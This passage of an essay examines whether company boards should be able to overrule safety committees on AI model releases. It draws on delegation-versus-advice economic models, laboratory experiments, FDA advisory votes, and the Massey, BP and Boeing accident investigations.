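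A company can also divide decisions by subject. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) shows that giving an agent control over one activity improves the agent's advice on another if the two are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. If they are substitutes, sharing control makes the advice worse. A board might let its committee set the security measures around a model while keeping the decision on how widely to release it. Better security makes a wide release more worthwhile, so the committee's advice on the release should improve. But if the company treats testing before release and monitoring afterwards as substitutes, giving the committee control of only one could worsen its advice on the other.

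### When the answer is yes or no

The argument for limiting the board's power to overrule a safety committee depends partly on the decision having many possible answers. A testing period, for example, can be a little too long, and the board will always want to shorten it. But a release decision is often yes or no, so the board can't adjust it slightly.

Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The board would release the model if the danger is below 0.5, and the committee only if it is below 0.4. The board's gain or loss from a release depends on how far the danger is below or above 0.5. The board hears only the committee's recommendation. If the committee refuses, the board knows only that the danger is between 0.4 and 1, or 0.7 on average, so it does best to accept the refusal. The committee therefore gets its way whether or not the board may override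 it. One refusal in six concerns a model the board would have released had it known the danger, but the board can't tell which refusals those are.

*Accept or Reject* reaches the same conclusion when the principal has no information of its own and the agent has a small bias. In that case, useful advice leads to the same decisions as delegation. If the principal has its own information, advice can do better than delegation. This supports letting a board lift refusals if it can recognise some of the mistaken ones, as in the example with 100 releases. To do so, the board would need information about the model's danger, since a sales forecast only affects how much the board wants the committee to be mistaken.

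A very cautious committee eventually loses its influence over a board that can overrule it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which an adviser wants the same answer whatever the facts, so its recommendation conveys no information. If most models are harmless, the board will also stop believing a cautious committee sooner than in the example, because more of the committee's refusals will be mistaken.

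Deimen and Szalay (2017) offer another argument for advice over delegation. In their model, the expert chooses what to learn about. An expert who will make the decision learns what matters to the expert, while one who has to persuade somebody else may learn things useful to both, and in those cases advice does better than delegation. A safety committee with the final word might spend all its time on the danger that interests its members most. If it had to convince the board, it might also study how likely the danger was and what a cheaper safeguard would achieve. This doesn't contradict Aghion and Tirole, whose concern was how hard the agent works, but it means that an agent who works harder doesn't always learn more useful things.

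### Whose losses the models count

All these results measure success by the principal's goals. The losses of 0.090 from delegation and 0.083 from guessing are the board's, and the public's may be very different.

Suppose the public wants exactly as much testing as the committee does, and the board wants three months less. If the committee decides, the public loses nothing. If the board decides alone, the public loses 0.083 because the board is less informed and 0.090 because it is less cautious, for a total of 0.173. With the same three-month disagreement, the public would still be better off with the committee in charge if it wanted only four days more testing than the board. A board can therefore be right, by its own standards, to keep the last word even when the public has good reason to want the committee to have it.

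The public might also want less testing than the board does, for example if a model could speed up the search for new medicines. A binding committee would then leave the public worse off too.

Under squared losses, testing for a month too little is also no worse than testing for a month too long. This is plainly wrong for a product that could kill thousands of people. A board that recognized the difference would want longer tests, which would bring its aims closer to the committee's, and it would lose less by delegating. If somebody else bears most of the harm, the board has less reason to want longer tests. The models are therefore best at showing how a board could get better information for its own purposes. A charter or a regulator has to decide whether those purposes are the right ones.

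### What a strict committee gets to hear

In these models the committee already has the facts or can discover them by working harder, but in a company it depends on management for many of them. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who decides how much to tell the directors. Better-informed directors give better advice but also supervise more closely. An independent board supervises more strictly, so the chief executive may tell it less, and shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

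A safety committee that can refuse releases has the same problem more severely. It has less to offer management in return for candour, since its main response to bad news is to block the release. Aghion and Tirole found a similar problem one level down. An agent whom the principal can overrule may withhold information if their aims differ enough, because an informed principal will take over the decision. An agent who has the final say always benefits from a better-informed principal. In a company with several layers, staff may withhold facts from the committee, and the committee from the board, because they expect to be overruled.

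In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive is free to withhold information. A company can remove much of that freedom by giving its safety committee its own evaluators and a direct line to staff, so the model doesn't imply that the committee should be friendly to management. These measures work best for facts that somebody has already recorded, and less well for a manager's private doubts or a test that nobody ran because the result might have been inconvenient. A company could also have one group help engineers fix problems early and another decide on the release, though the engineers would have to trust the first group not to pass everything on.

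### Arguments about appointments, unused powers and capture

Some of the most common arguments about safety vetoes have no formal model behind them. One is that giving a post a veto changes who gets appointed to it. Management might accept a stubborn and very capable expert as an adviser, but appoint someone more agreeable if that person could block a release. If so, the fair comparison is between a strong adviser without a veto and a weaker one with a veto.

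Suppose a hypothetical company faces ten dangers. A strong adviser without a veto notices nine and persuades management to act on half of them, which stops 4.5 on average. An agreeable appointee with a veto notices four and stops all four, so the veto makes things slightly worse. But if the strong adviser persuades management only a third of the time, that stops only three dangers, and the weaker appointee with a veto does better. The argument against a veto is therefore strongest in companies that already listen to their experts, where a veto is least necessary.

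The testing example suggests that losing a committee's knowledge is worse than losing its caution. Suppose the public wants three months more testing than the board does. The public's loss is 0.090 under a binding committee whose members know the facts but share the board's preferences. It is 0.173 under a cautious advisory committee that the board ignores, because nobody uses what the committee knows. The binding committee loses this advantage if its members also know nothing. A company that gives a committee binding powers should therefore worry at least as much about its members' expertise as about their attitudes. The company can also take appointments away from management, as Facebook's privacy settlement partly did. Binding powers can also improve a committee's membership, since some careful experts will refuse a job in which anyone can ignore them.

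Defenders of an unused veto say that it deters, because managers fix or withdraw dangerous plans before the committee sees them. Critics say that the committee has stopped paying attention. Both explanations predict no stops, so counting stops does little to show which is right. Even if a vigilant committee stopped something in one year out of five and a neglectful one never did, a year without a stop would be weak evidence of neglect. If the two kinds were equally likely at first, the odds would change only to five to four in favour of neglect.

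Records of whether a committee got plans changed are more informative. If vigilant committees get at least one plan changed in nine years out of ten, and neglectful ones in only one year out of ten, then a year without any changed plan is nine times as likely with a neglectful committee as with a vigilant one. An unused override is also ambiguous. The board may respect its committee, or the committee may have learned which refusals the board will accept and stopped making others. Dated drafts of the committee's opinions would help to distinguish the two.

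People also object that a binding committee may become captured or overcautious. A captured committee serves the company it is supposed to check, often because the company pays its members and decides whether to reappoint them. A committee may become overcautious because outsiders will blame it for an accident but hardly ever for blocking a useful product, so refusing is safer for its members. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own proposals, and compare it to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, rather than the outcome, but they accept that this only reduces the problem.

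A board can correct a captured committee if it can block what the committee approves, and an overcautious one if it can allow what the committee refuses. Instead of giving its board a general override, a company worried about overcaution could limit how long a refusal lasts without fresh evidence, require written reasons that say what would change the committee's mind, or let a second group of experts hear an appeal. Each of these alternatives brings in more information about the danger, which an override by the directors may not do.

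### Testing whether a power to stop is real

In the models, everyone knows who may decide and believes that the rule will hold. The committee in the testing example is candid because it expects the board to let its decision stand. Real boards can often take back powers they have granted, so a promise the board can break without consequence won't produce the same candour.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a practical check in *Who Can Say No?* A company that says somebody can stop a dangerous project should be able to give four things:

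- a named person with the authority to decide, who can later explain the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or a plain admission that neither has happened.

If any of the four is missing, they would publish the answer as a non-answer. They would rather a company say it has "not yet stopped anything" than describe its procedures. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops may mean that the committee is alert or that the company's earlier checks are poor. They consider the most informative figure to be the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything.

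The economists assume that formal authority has become real, and the test supplies evidence on whether it has. The name and the date make it harder for a company to deny later that the power existed. The number gives outsiders a rough idea of whether the committee influences decisions, which an organisation chart can't show. If one stop has held, the committee has reason to believe that the next one will too, and therefore to investigate and report honestly.

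But a company could pass the test and still have a board that lifts every important refusal. None of the four items records who can reverse a stop or how often that has happened, although another part of the proposals calls for a map of override powers. A rehearsed stop shows that the switch works and that staff know the procedure, but it puts little at risk, so it doesn't show what directors will do when a stop threatens the year's most important product. The test would be better with a fifth item that records how many refusals the board wanted to lift, how many it did lift, and its reasons.

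The test also can't show how much the committee knows or how far its aims differ from the board's, the two things that matter most in the models. A named person may be ignorant, and the changes in a long list of changed decisions may be trivial. Naming one person may even encourage the overcaution that the authors worry about. They present the four items as a starting point and say that no theory proves their measures will work. Three authors also disclose that they develop tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records. The models also have a gap in their evidence, since their predictions about candour and effort depend on people reasoning as the mathematics assumes, which economists have tried to check in the laboratory.

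## Experiments and statistics on advice, veto and authority

Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a safety committee will do less work if the board can overrule it. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a card game and tested it on 504 people, mostly students in Zurich, who played for money. Players without authority did even less work than the model predicts. Players with authority often kept it even when doing so cost them money.

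### Keeping authority at a cost

Each round of the game paired a principal with an agent. The principal started with authority and could hand it to the agent for the round. Both players were then shown 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was best for the principal, another was best for the agent, and the other 33 paid nothing. Each player chose how hard to search, from 0 to 100, and that number was the player's percentage chance of seeing every card. Searching harder cost more. The player without authority then recommended a card, and the player with authority picked one.

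Both players earned 40 points from their own best card. In two versions of the game, the principal also earned 35 points from the agent's best card, so the principal lost little by delegating and encouraged the agent to search. In the model, a principal interested only in money would always delegate in these versions. Real principals delegated in 35.5 per cent of rounds in one version and 42.7 per cent in the other, and earned 30 and 45 per cent more on average when they did. When the agent's best card paid the principal only 20 points, keeping authority was the right choice, and principals kept it about 85 per cent of the time.

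Fehr and colleagues asked the principals who kept authority how hard they expected the agents to search. By the principals' own estimates, delegating would have earned them more in 68 per cent of cases in one version and 92 per cent in the other, so most of them weren't simply too pessimistic about the agents. Practice helped only a little. In a 50-round game with a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated in only 56.5 per cent of the last 25 rounds. The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. Some delegated, found their best card and then saw the agent choose a different one. These principals were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had found nothing, though both had earned the same.

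The agents had good reason to expect that their work would often be wasted, because principals who could see the cards always chose their own favourite. But many agents searched less than the odds justified. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 30 and 50 per cent of the players without authority didn't search at all, even though a little searching cost almost nothing.

Directors may therefore want the final say for its own sake, so their reluctance to give it up is poor evidence that the company needs them to have it. The results on effort are harder to apply to a safety committee, whose members have professional reputations and may fear an accident. The students were looking for a prize, and their bad choices harmed nobody outside the game. Since half or more of the players without authority kept searching, a company that wants an advisory committee could try to find people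 who work hard even without the final say.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, give a more favourable picture of keeping control. In their game, played by 466 people in Amsterdam, the worker already knew the facts, so the effort of learning them wasn't a factor. The manager could hear from the worker and then choose one of three projects, or let the worker choose, with or without ruling out some of the projects. In three of the four possible situations, both players wanted the same project. In the fourth, the project that paid the worker 120 points paid the manager only 10. The researchers set the chance of this conflict at 25, 40 or 60 per cent.

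Managers kept the decision in 63, 65 and 71 per cent of cases as the chance of conflict rose. This time, keeping it was not obviously a mistake. When the researchers imposed each arrangement in turn, managers earned significantly more by taking advice than by delegating at a 40 per cent chance of conflict, and there was no significant difference at the other two levels. Workers almost always told the truth when both sides wanted the same thing. When their interests conflicted, workers admitted it or declined to advise in no more than 12 per cent of cases and lied in the rest. At a 60 per cent chance of conflict, managers would have done better to ignore the workers and pick the same project every time.

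Managers were more willing to delegate when they could limit the worker's choice. With a 40 per cent chance of conflict, they delegated in 35 per cent of cases when they could rule out some projects, but in only 15 per cent when they had to hand over the whole choice. Workers hardly ever retaliated against the limits, even when punishing the manager would have cost them little. A board might accept a binding committee more readily if its power covered only certain dangers.

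### Advice and take-it-or-leave-it proposals

Economists have also tested Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument for the closed rule, under which a decision-maker can't change a committee's proposal. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) compares this rule to the position of a corporate board, which can usually reject a proposal but can't enact one of its own.

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, ran the main experiment with 320 students in Hong Kong. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it to one or two advisers. A decision-maker who couldn't see the number tried to choose one as close to it as possible. One adviser wanted the choice to be 10 points too high, or 20 in some sessions. The second adviser, if there was one, wanted it too low by the same amount. Under the open rule,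 the decision-maker heard the advice and could choose any number. Under the closed rule, the decision-maker could only accept the first adviser's proposal or settle for 50, and the second adviser could only comment.

The one-adviser version has the same structure as the earlier example about months of safety testing. A disagreement of 10 points out of 100 corresponds to one month out of ten, so we can compare the students' results with the theory. The table gives the average squared error, and lower is better for the decision-maker.

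| Arrangement | Advisers want 10 points too many or too few | Advisers want 20 points too many or too few |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, always choose 50 (calculated) | 833 | 833 |
| One adviser, open rule, best result in theory | 308 | 608 |
| One adviser, open rule, students | 134 | 383 |
| Two advisers, open rule, students | 94 | 307 |
| Two advisers, closed rule, students | 131 | 368 |
| One adviser decides and takes its favourite number (calculated) | 93 | 347 |

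Advice worked much better than the theory predicts. Advisers revealed more than was in their interest, as they do in most experiments of this kind, and the error with one adviser was less than half the predicted figure when the disagreement was small. Letting the adviser decide would still have been better, but by about 40 points instead of the predicted 215. This weakens the argument that a board must limit its own power in order to get honest advice, at least if committee members are as candid as these students. The figure of 134 is rough because it averages four groups whose errors ranged from 88 to 207.

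A second adviser with the opposite bias didn't improve the results significantly, partly because both advisers exaggerated. Their recommendations were on average 48 points apart when their favourite numbers were 20 points apart, and 75 points apart when their favourite numbers were 40 points apart. Battaglini and colleagues think decision-makers who heard such different advice often ignored it and chose 50. When the favourite numbers were 40 points apart, almost 11 per cent of choices were within half a point of 50, although the right answer was in that range only 0.5 per cent of the time. Some students may instead have averaged recommendations of 0 and 100, which also gives 50.

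Directors who hear opposite advice from management and the safety committee may also choose the default set by the company's rules, so it matters whether that default is to release or to delay.

The closed rule didn't produce significantly better information than the open rule, and it let the first adviser pull the answer further towards its own preference. When the disagreement was small, this pull averaged six or seven points under the closed rule, compared with about one point under the open rule. Decision-makers did somewhat worse under the closed rule, but the difference was of borderline significance for the small disagreement and could easily have been due to chance for the large one. In a follow-up, the second adviser could give a range instead of a single number, and the closed-rule error for the small disagreement fell from 131 to 75. This suggests that a critic needs to be able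 to express uncertainty.

This is only weak evidence against giving a safety committee binding powers. The experiment didn't test a closed rule with a single committee, and its fallback was a number near the middle of the range rather than a decision not to release a product. The first adviser's influence is a loss only for the decision-maker, and the public might benefit from it.

Binding powers may have other drawbacks. *Veto power in committees* (2010) found that groups in which one member could block decisions took longer to decide and reached less consensus. A delay is expensive for the company, but it also gives engineers time to find a fault. In an experiment by Fehrler, advising one at a time encouraged experts to gather information, while deciding as a group helped them combine what they knew. A board that questions each safety specialist separately might therefore get more work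 from them but a worse overall judgement.

### How often a regulator overrules its advisers

The FDA, the US drug regulator, has a long public record of decisions made after expert advice. It can ask a panel of outside experts to vote on whether to approve a drug or restrict one already on sale, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the agency's later decisions. The agency departed from the advice 22 per cent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than its advisers.

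In *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, Brennan (2019) counts 62 cases in which the FDA was stricter than the panel and 21 in which it was more lenient. Most of the stricter decisions were about new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those products. Only nine of the more lenient decisions were approvals that the panel had opposed. The other twelve concerned products already on sale, where the agency failed to add a warning, restrict use or withdraw the product within a year of the panel's vote.

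Zhang and colleagues describe the agency as more conservative than its advisers. In both kinds of disagreement, though, the agency mostly left things as they were, keeping new products off the market and allowing existing ones to stay. A safety committee may therefore find it harder to get a product recalled than to stop a launch, even when the body above it earns nothing from sales.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021 and tracked the results until November 2022. By then, the FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent, but the direction of the disagreements had changed over time. One year after a vote on a new drug, the agency had approved 85 per cent of those the panel supported and had not approved 88 per cent of those it opposed. By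 the end of the study, the agency had approved 97 per cent of the supported drugs and 33 per cent of the opposed drugs (20 of 60).

Many of those 20 approvals weren't overrides in the ordinary sense. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, so the companies often had time to collect new evidence. The agency seldom asked the panel to look at that evidence, but the six panels it did consult again after a no vote all changed their minds. Other cases look more like overrides. Advisers voted to wait for trial results before approving the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results were available.

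On safety measures, the earlier study found disagreement at 13 of 27 meetings, and the later one at 3 of 26. Part of the gap probably arises because the earlier study counted a response that took more than a year as a refusal. That method may be reasonable, since patients could be taking the drug during the delay. Both studies also reduce a long discussion to a single yes or no, which leaves out the doubts that members expressed as they voted.

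High agreement doesn't prove that the panels had much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have persuaded the FDA, predicted what it already meant to do, or answered questions that the agency had framed to get the answer it wanted. In the Zurich experiment, principals followed a recommendation 94 per cent of the time if they had no information of their own, and ignored it if they did. The FDA has its own scientists, so it probably agrees with outside advisers more because they share its aims than because it lacks information.

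The agency also consulted its panels less often, holding 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Cost and the pandemic may explain some of the decline. An agreement rate can't show what the experts would have said about drugs they didn't review.

Company boards may overrule their committees more often than the FDA does, or in a different direction. The FDA earns nothing from a successful drug and gets much of the blame for a dangerous one, while a board gains from a successful launch. A board could well be less cautious than the FDA when it makes the final decision.

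### Approval against advice: aducanumab

In June 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after the agency's advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. The FDA relied on the drug's effect on a proxy for clinical benefit, not on proof that it helped patients. Several advisers resigned in protest, and the agency's acting head called for an internal investigation, according to Fox Business' *FDA approval of Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm 'rife with irregularities,' House report says*.

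*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) presents the results of an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. They found that the FDA had considered the drug under its ordinary procedure for nine months, then abruptly switched to *accelerated approval*, which requires less proof of benefit at the outset. The panel had voted before the switch, so the agency could say that it was answering a different question from the panel's. Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) reported that the FDA and Biogen had also worked together on the panel's briefing document, which didn't adequately reflect disagreement among the agency's staff.

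The advisers voted no anyway. A less confident panel might have voted yes after reading a document that played down the scientists' doubts, and the case would then have counted as an agreement in the statistics.

The resignations didn't reverse the approval. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had more effect because it decided separately what to pay for. It refused to cover aducanumab except for patients in clinical trials, even after Biogen cut the annual price from $56,000 to $28,000. The drug later left the market. An AI company that overrules its safety committee usually faces no comparable buyer, since millions of customers decide individually and many can't judge the danger.

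The case also led the health department's inspector general to review 24 accelerated approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) identified problems with three. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* lists them as a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, one for preterm birth, and aducanumab. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers, its advisers or both. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) explains that the preterm birth drug has also left the market and that the trial meant to confirm the muscular dystrophy drug's benefit is late. In the other 21 cases, any panel the FDA consulted had supported approval.

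Three drugs are too few to show that overriding experts usually ends badly. The inspector general also reviewed only drugs that the FDA had approved, so the sample excludes any useful drug that the agency rejected on experts' mistaken advice.

### Evidence from companies

Meta's Oversight Board allows something close to a direct comparison between binding and non-binding decisions, because the same people make both. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but may reject them. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

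Meta complies more with the Oversight Board's binding decisions than with its recommendations, but the binding decisions also matter less to the company. They concern single posts, while a recommendation can call for a policy change that affects millions of users or the suspension of a prime minister, who can retaliate. The higher compliance therefore doesn't show that Meta would accept a binding decision about an important product. Totals for the recommendations can also overstate the board's influence if they count partial implementation, or work that Meta says it already does, as compliance.

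Banks provide evidence about larger stakes. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management, using factors such as whether a bank had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during the crisis.

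Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. The usual measures of good governance, including board independence, mostly made no significant difference, and some were associated with worse results. A direct reporting line to the board may therefore have mattered more than the board's formal independence.

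Neither study measured whether the risk officer could stop a deal or how often anyone overruled the officer. The results fit the idea that directors make better decisions when management can't filter the warnings they receive, which supports better advice as much as it supports a veto. Caution may also have led some banks both to choose strong risk officers and to avoid dangerous mortgages, in which case a reckless bank would gain little by copying their reporting line. Researchers can adjust for a bank's size and past performance much more easily than for how careful its directors are.

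A comparison of injury rates at companies with and without a safety committee on the board would face the same difficulty, and it could also miss differences in the risk of disaster. Injuries are common enough to count, but most are minor, and a company can reduce falls and cuts without becoming any better at preventing an explosion. Disasters are too rare for this kind of comparison. Suppose a disaster strikes 1 per cent of companies each year and a strong committee halves the risk. To have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, a study would need roughly 4,700 years of company records in each group, which ten companies would take more than four centuries to produce.

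Nobody has published counts of refusals and overrides at AI companies. These would provide useful evidence much sooner than counts of catastrophes, because refusals are far more common. Nobody has run an experiment that randomly assigns AI companies, or projects within one company, to committees with or without the final say. A company could try this with minor decisions and compare how thoroughly the two kinds of committee investigate and how often each is right.

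## Accidents at companies that had safety bodies

After a major accident, investigators can read the memos and question the people involved, so they can establish things that statistics leave out, such as what the safety body knew, whether it tried to stop the work, and who overruled or bypassed it. Their reports describe three kinds of failure: someone overrides the body's refusal, the body never refuses because nobody tells it about the danger, or it knows enough to object but does nothing. Making refusals binding directly prevents only the first.

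### Massey Energy

In January 2006 a fire killed two miners at Aracoma, a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy, the largest coal producer in central Appalachia. About a month later Massey's board made an existing committee responsible for safety, according to CtW Investment Group's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2010). The letter urged shareholders to vote against the committee's members. CtW worked with union pension funds and was campaigning against the board, but it took most of its figures from public records.

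In 2008, Massey settled a shareholder lawsuit over its safety and environmental record. The settlement required the safety committee to report to the board every quarter on whether Massey was obeying mine safety law. It also created the position of vice president for safety practices, according to Motley Rice's *Massey Energy Corporate Governance*. The committee's listed duties were to review, assess, report and recommend, and didn't include closing a dangerous part of a mine. One of the three members whom CtW opposed was Massey's president, who worked for the chief executive, Don Blankenship.

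On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. The Governor's Independent Investigation Panel in West Virginia concluded in May 2011 that Massey could have prevented the explosion. It blamed poor ventilation, a failure to neutralise coal dust with crushed limestone, and badly maintained water sprays.

Massey's directors had plenty of warning. Federal citations against the company for safety violations rose every year, from 4,698 in 2005 to 10,653 in 2009. At Upper Big Branch in 2009, inspectors issued 48 orders to withdraw miners because of repeated serious violations, nearly 19 times the national rate. According to Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, the directors argued that citations were rising because the regulator had become stricter with every coal company, and that Massey's violations per day of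 inspection were slightly below the industry average in 2009. They had also commissioned a programme to find and remove hazards.

More inspections produce more citations, but the number of inspection days doesn't explain the withdrawal orders. Massey had also already pleaded guilty to criminal violations over the Aracoma fire.

The committee also sought little information. KUNC's *Unsealed Documents Reveal Lax Attention To Safety Before Mine Blast* (2011) reported, citing court papers that a Charleston Gazette journalist had studied, that the committee began collecting data from Massey's compliance system only after the explosion. The settlement required the new vice president for safety to report to the committee, but the vice president reported to Blankenship instead.

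The directors did receive one reassuring figure. Massey measured safety by the rate of injuries that kept people off work, and it reported a 13.9 per cent fall in that rate in 2009. Blankenship needed only a 2 per cent fall to earn the maximum bonus for this measure, $225,000. Investigators later found more than two dozen injuries at Upper Big Branch that Massey hadn't reported.

Some foremen at the mine tried to stop work over safety. Brian Collins found too little air in his section and kept his crew from cutting coal for about an hour, until somebody fixed the ventilation. The next day a vice president suspended him for three days for "poor work performance". Another foreman, Dean Jones, shut down his section for lack of air and, according to his wife, received a message from the mine's president to "get it in the coal". The panel also found that managers told foremen who stopped production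 over a danger to record only "downtime", so a director reading the production reports couldn't have seen which stops were for safety.

Outside pressure had worked better, at least briefly. In December 2007 the federal regulator warned Upper Big Branch that it might face much stricter enforcement, which could have meant frequent shutdowns. The mine quickly cut its rate of violations by more than 30 per cent and avoided the stricter enforcement, but violations then rose again. The timing supports CtW's inference that Massey could obey the rules when it made them a priority.

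The board's strongest power was to dismiss Blankenship. Two directors resigned in 2007 and criticised their colleagues for insisting on keeping him. After the explosion, the lead independent director still publicly supported him for several months. Blankenship left in December 2010. A jury later convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and he served a year in prison.

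Strine, then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, thought the shareholders' claims against the directors would probably survive a motion to dismiss. He wrote that directors of a company with a record of lawbreaking couldn't rely, at that stage, on "the appearance of compliance motion". But he declined to block Massey's sale to a competitor, Alpha Natural Resources. The sale ended the case because Massey's former shareholders lost their right to sue on its behalf, as the court later confirmed in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. No court decided whether the committee's members had failed in their duty. Alpha agreed to $209 million in payments and safety investments, according to Coal Age's *Alpha Settles with DOJ on UBB Mine Explosion*.

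### BP

BP's board already had a committee that covered safety, ethics and the environment when an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 in March 2005. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Consultants had surveyed the refinery's workers a few months earlier and found that many feared this kind of disaster.

BP set up an independent inquiry under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, after the federal accident investigator urged it to. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished *personal safety*, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from *process safety*, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP had improved personal safety and took this as evidence of process safety. The panel wrote that the injury figures had "created a false sense of confidence".

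The directors relied on what management told them, and no refusal on safety grounds reached them to override. The panel found a wide gap between how safe BP thought its refineries were and how safe they actually were, which could arise without anyone hiding anything. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* reported that the panel also found BP "did not effectively incorporate process safety into management decision-making".

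The investigators mainly recommended ways for BP to become better informed about safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to adopt new ways of measuring it. The Baker panel wanted the directors to monitor the refineries more closely, and BP hired panel member Duane Wilson to report to the board on the refineries' progress.

Five years after Texas City, another part of BP had a disaster. On 20 April 2010, the company's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The presidential commission on the spill (2011) described a series of risky choices on the well. A contractor had calculated with a computer model that the well needed 21 devices to centre the steel pipe before cementing, but BP's team used six. People on the rig then explained away pressure test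 results that indicated the well wasn't sealed. The commission concluded that BP lacked adequate controls to ensure that such decisions were sound.

A board committee that meets a few times a year can't review a choice that engineers make in an afternoon, so someone closer to the work needs the power to stop it. Every worker on the rig at the Macondo well had authority to halt an unsafe job, but the crew thought the well was under control. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists corporate governance among the key issues in the accident, alongside risk management and safety indicators, so the problems that followed Texas City were still a concern.

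BP afterwards created a Safety and Operational Risk division, which placed its own specialists in the operating businesses and gave them authority to intervene in technical work. The division could act much faster than a committee of directors, but it reported to the chief executive, who could overrule it. Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and served on the Baker panel, joined BP's board in November 2010.

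### Boeing

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had safety bodies within management, but no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The board's audit committee dealt with risk but concentrated on finance. Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, described these arrangements in a 2021 ruling that allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the directors to proceed, drawing on a complaint that quoted Boeing's internal records. The board set aside no regular time for aircraft safety, and no procedure required managers to report safety problems to it. After the first 737 MAX crash, more than three weeks passed before the directors held a call about it, and attendance was optional. They accepted management's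 assurance that the aircraft was safe.

A House of Representatives committee (2020) found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Several Boeing employees whose job was to represent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but Boeing kept the line running. Its response shows how it treated a request to stop, but not that stopping would have prevented the two crashes, because investigators didn't trace them to those factory conditions.

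Boeing's directors knew little about safety before the first 737 MAX crash, largely because they had never arranged to be told. They had less excuse after it, when they could have demanded an independent investigation or pressed for a grounding. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. The US grounding lasted 20 months, and Boeing could lobby against it but had no authority to lift it.

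The directors settled the lawsuit for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also required Boeing to have directors with safety experience and an ombudsperson to whom certain employees could take concerns. Boeing had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board in August 2019, along with a new safety organisation within management. The committee oversaw the safety of design, production and operation, but Boeing didn't need its approval for each aircraft.

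Boeing's safety committee was more than four years old when a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without four bolts, and there was no record of the removal to prompt an inspection. The National Transportation Safety Board (2025) blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff, and also criticised the FAA's enforcement.

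Boeing's directors could have asked how often workers removed parts without recording it, a problem that earlier audits had identified, though it would be unfair to expect them to notice four missing bolts. In February 2024, an expert panel that the FAA appointed under a 2020 law reported that senior managers and other employees had very different impressions of Boeing's safety culture, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The new committee had put safety on the board's agenda, but it still depended on factory workers to report problems, and some might have thought it safer not to.

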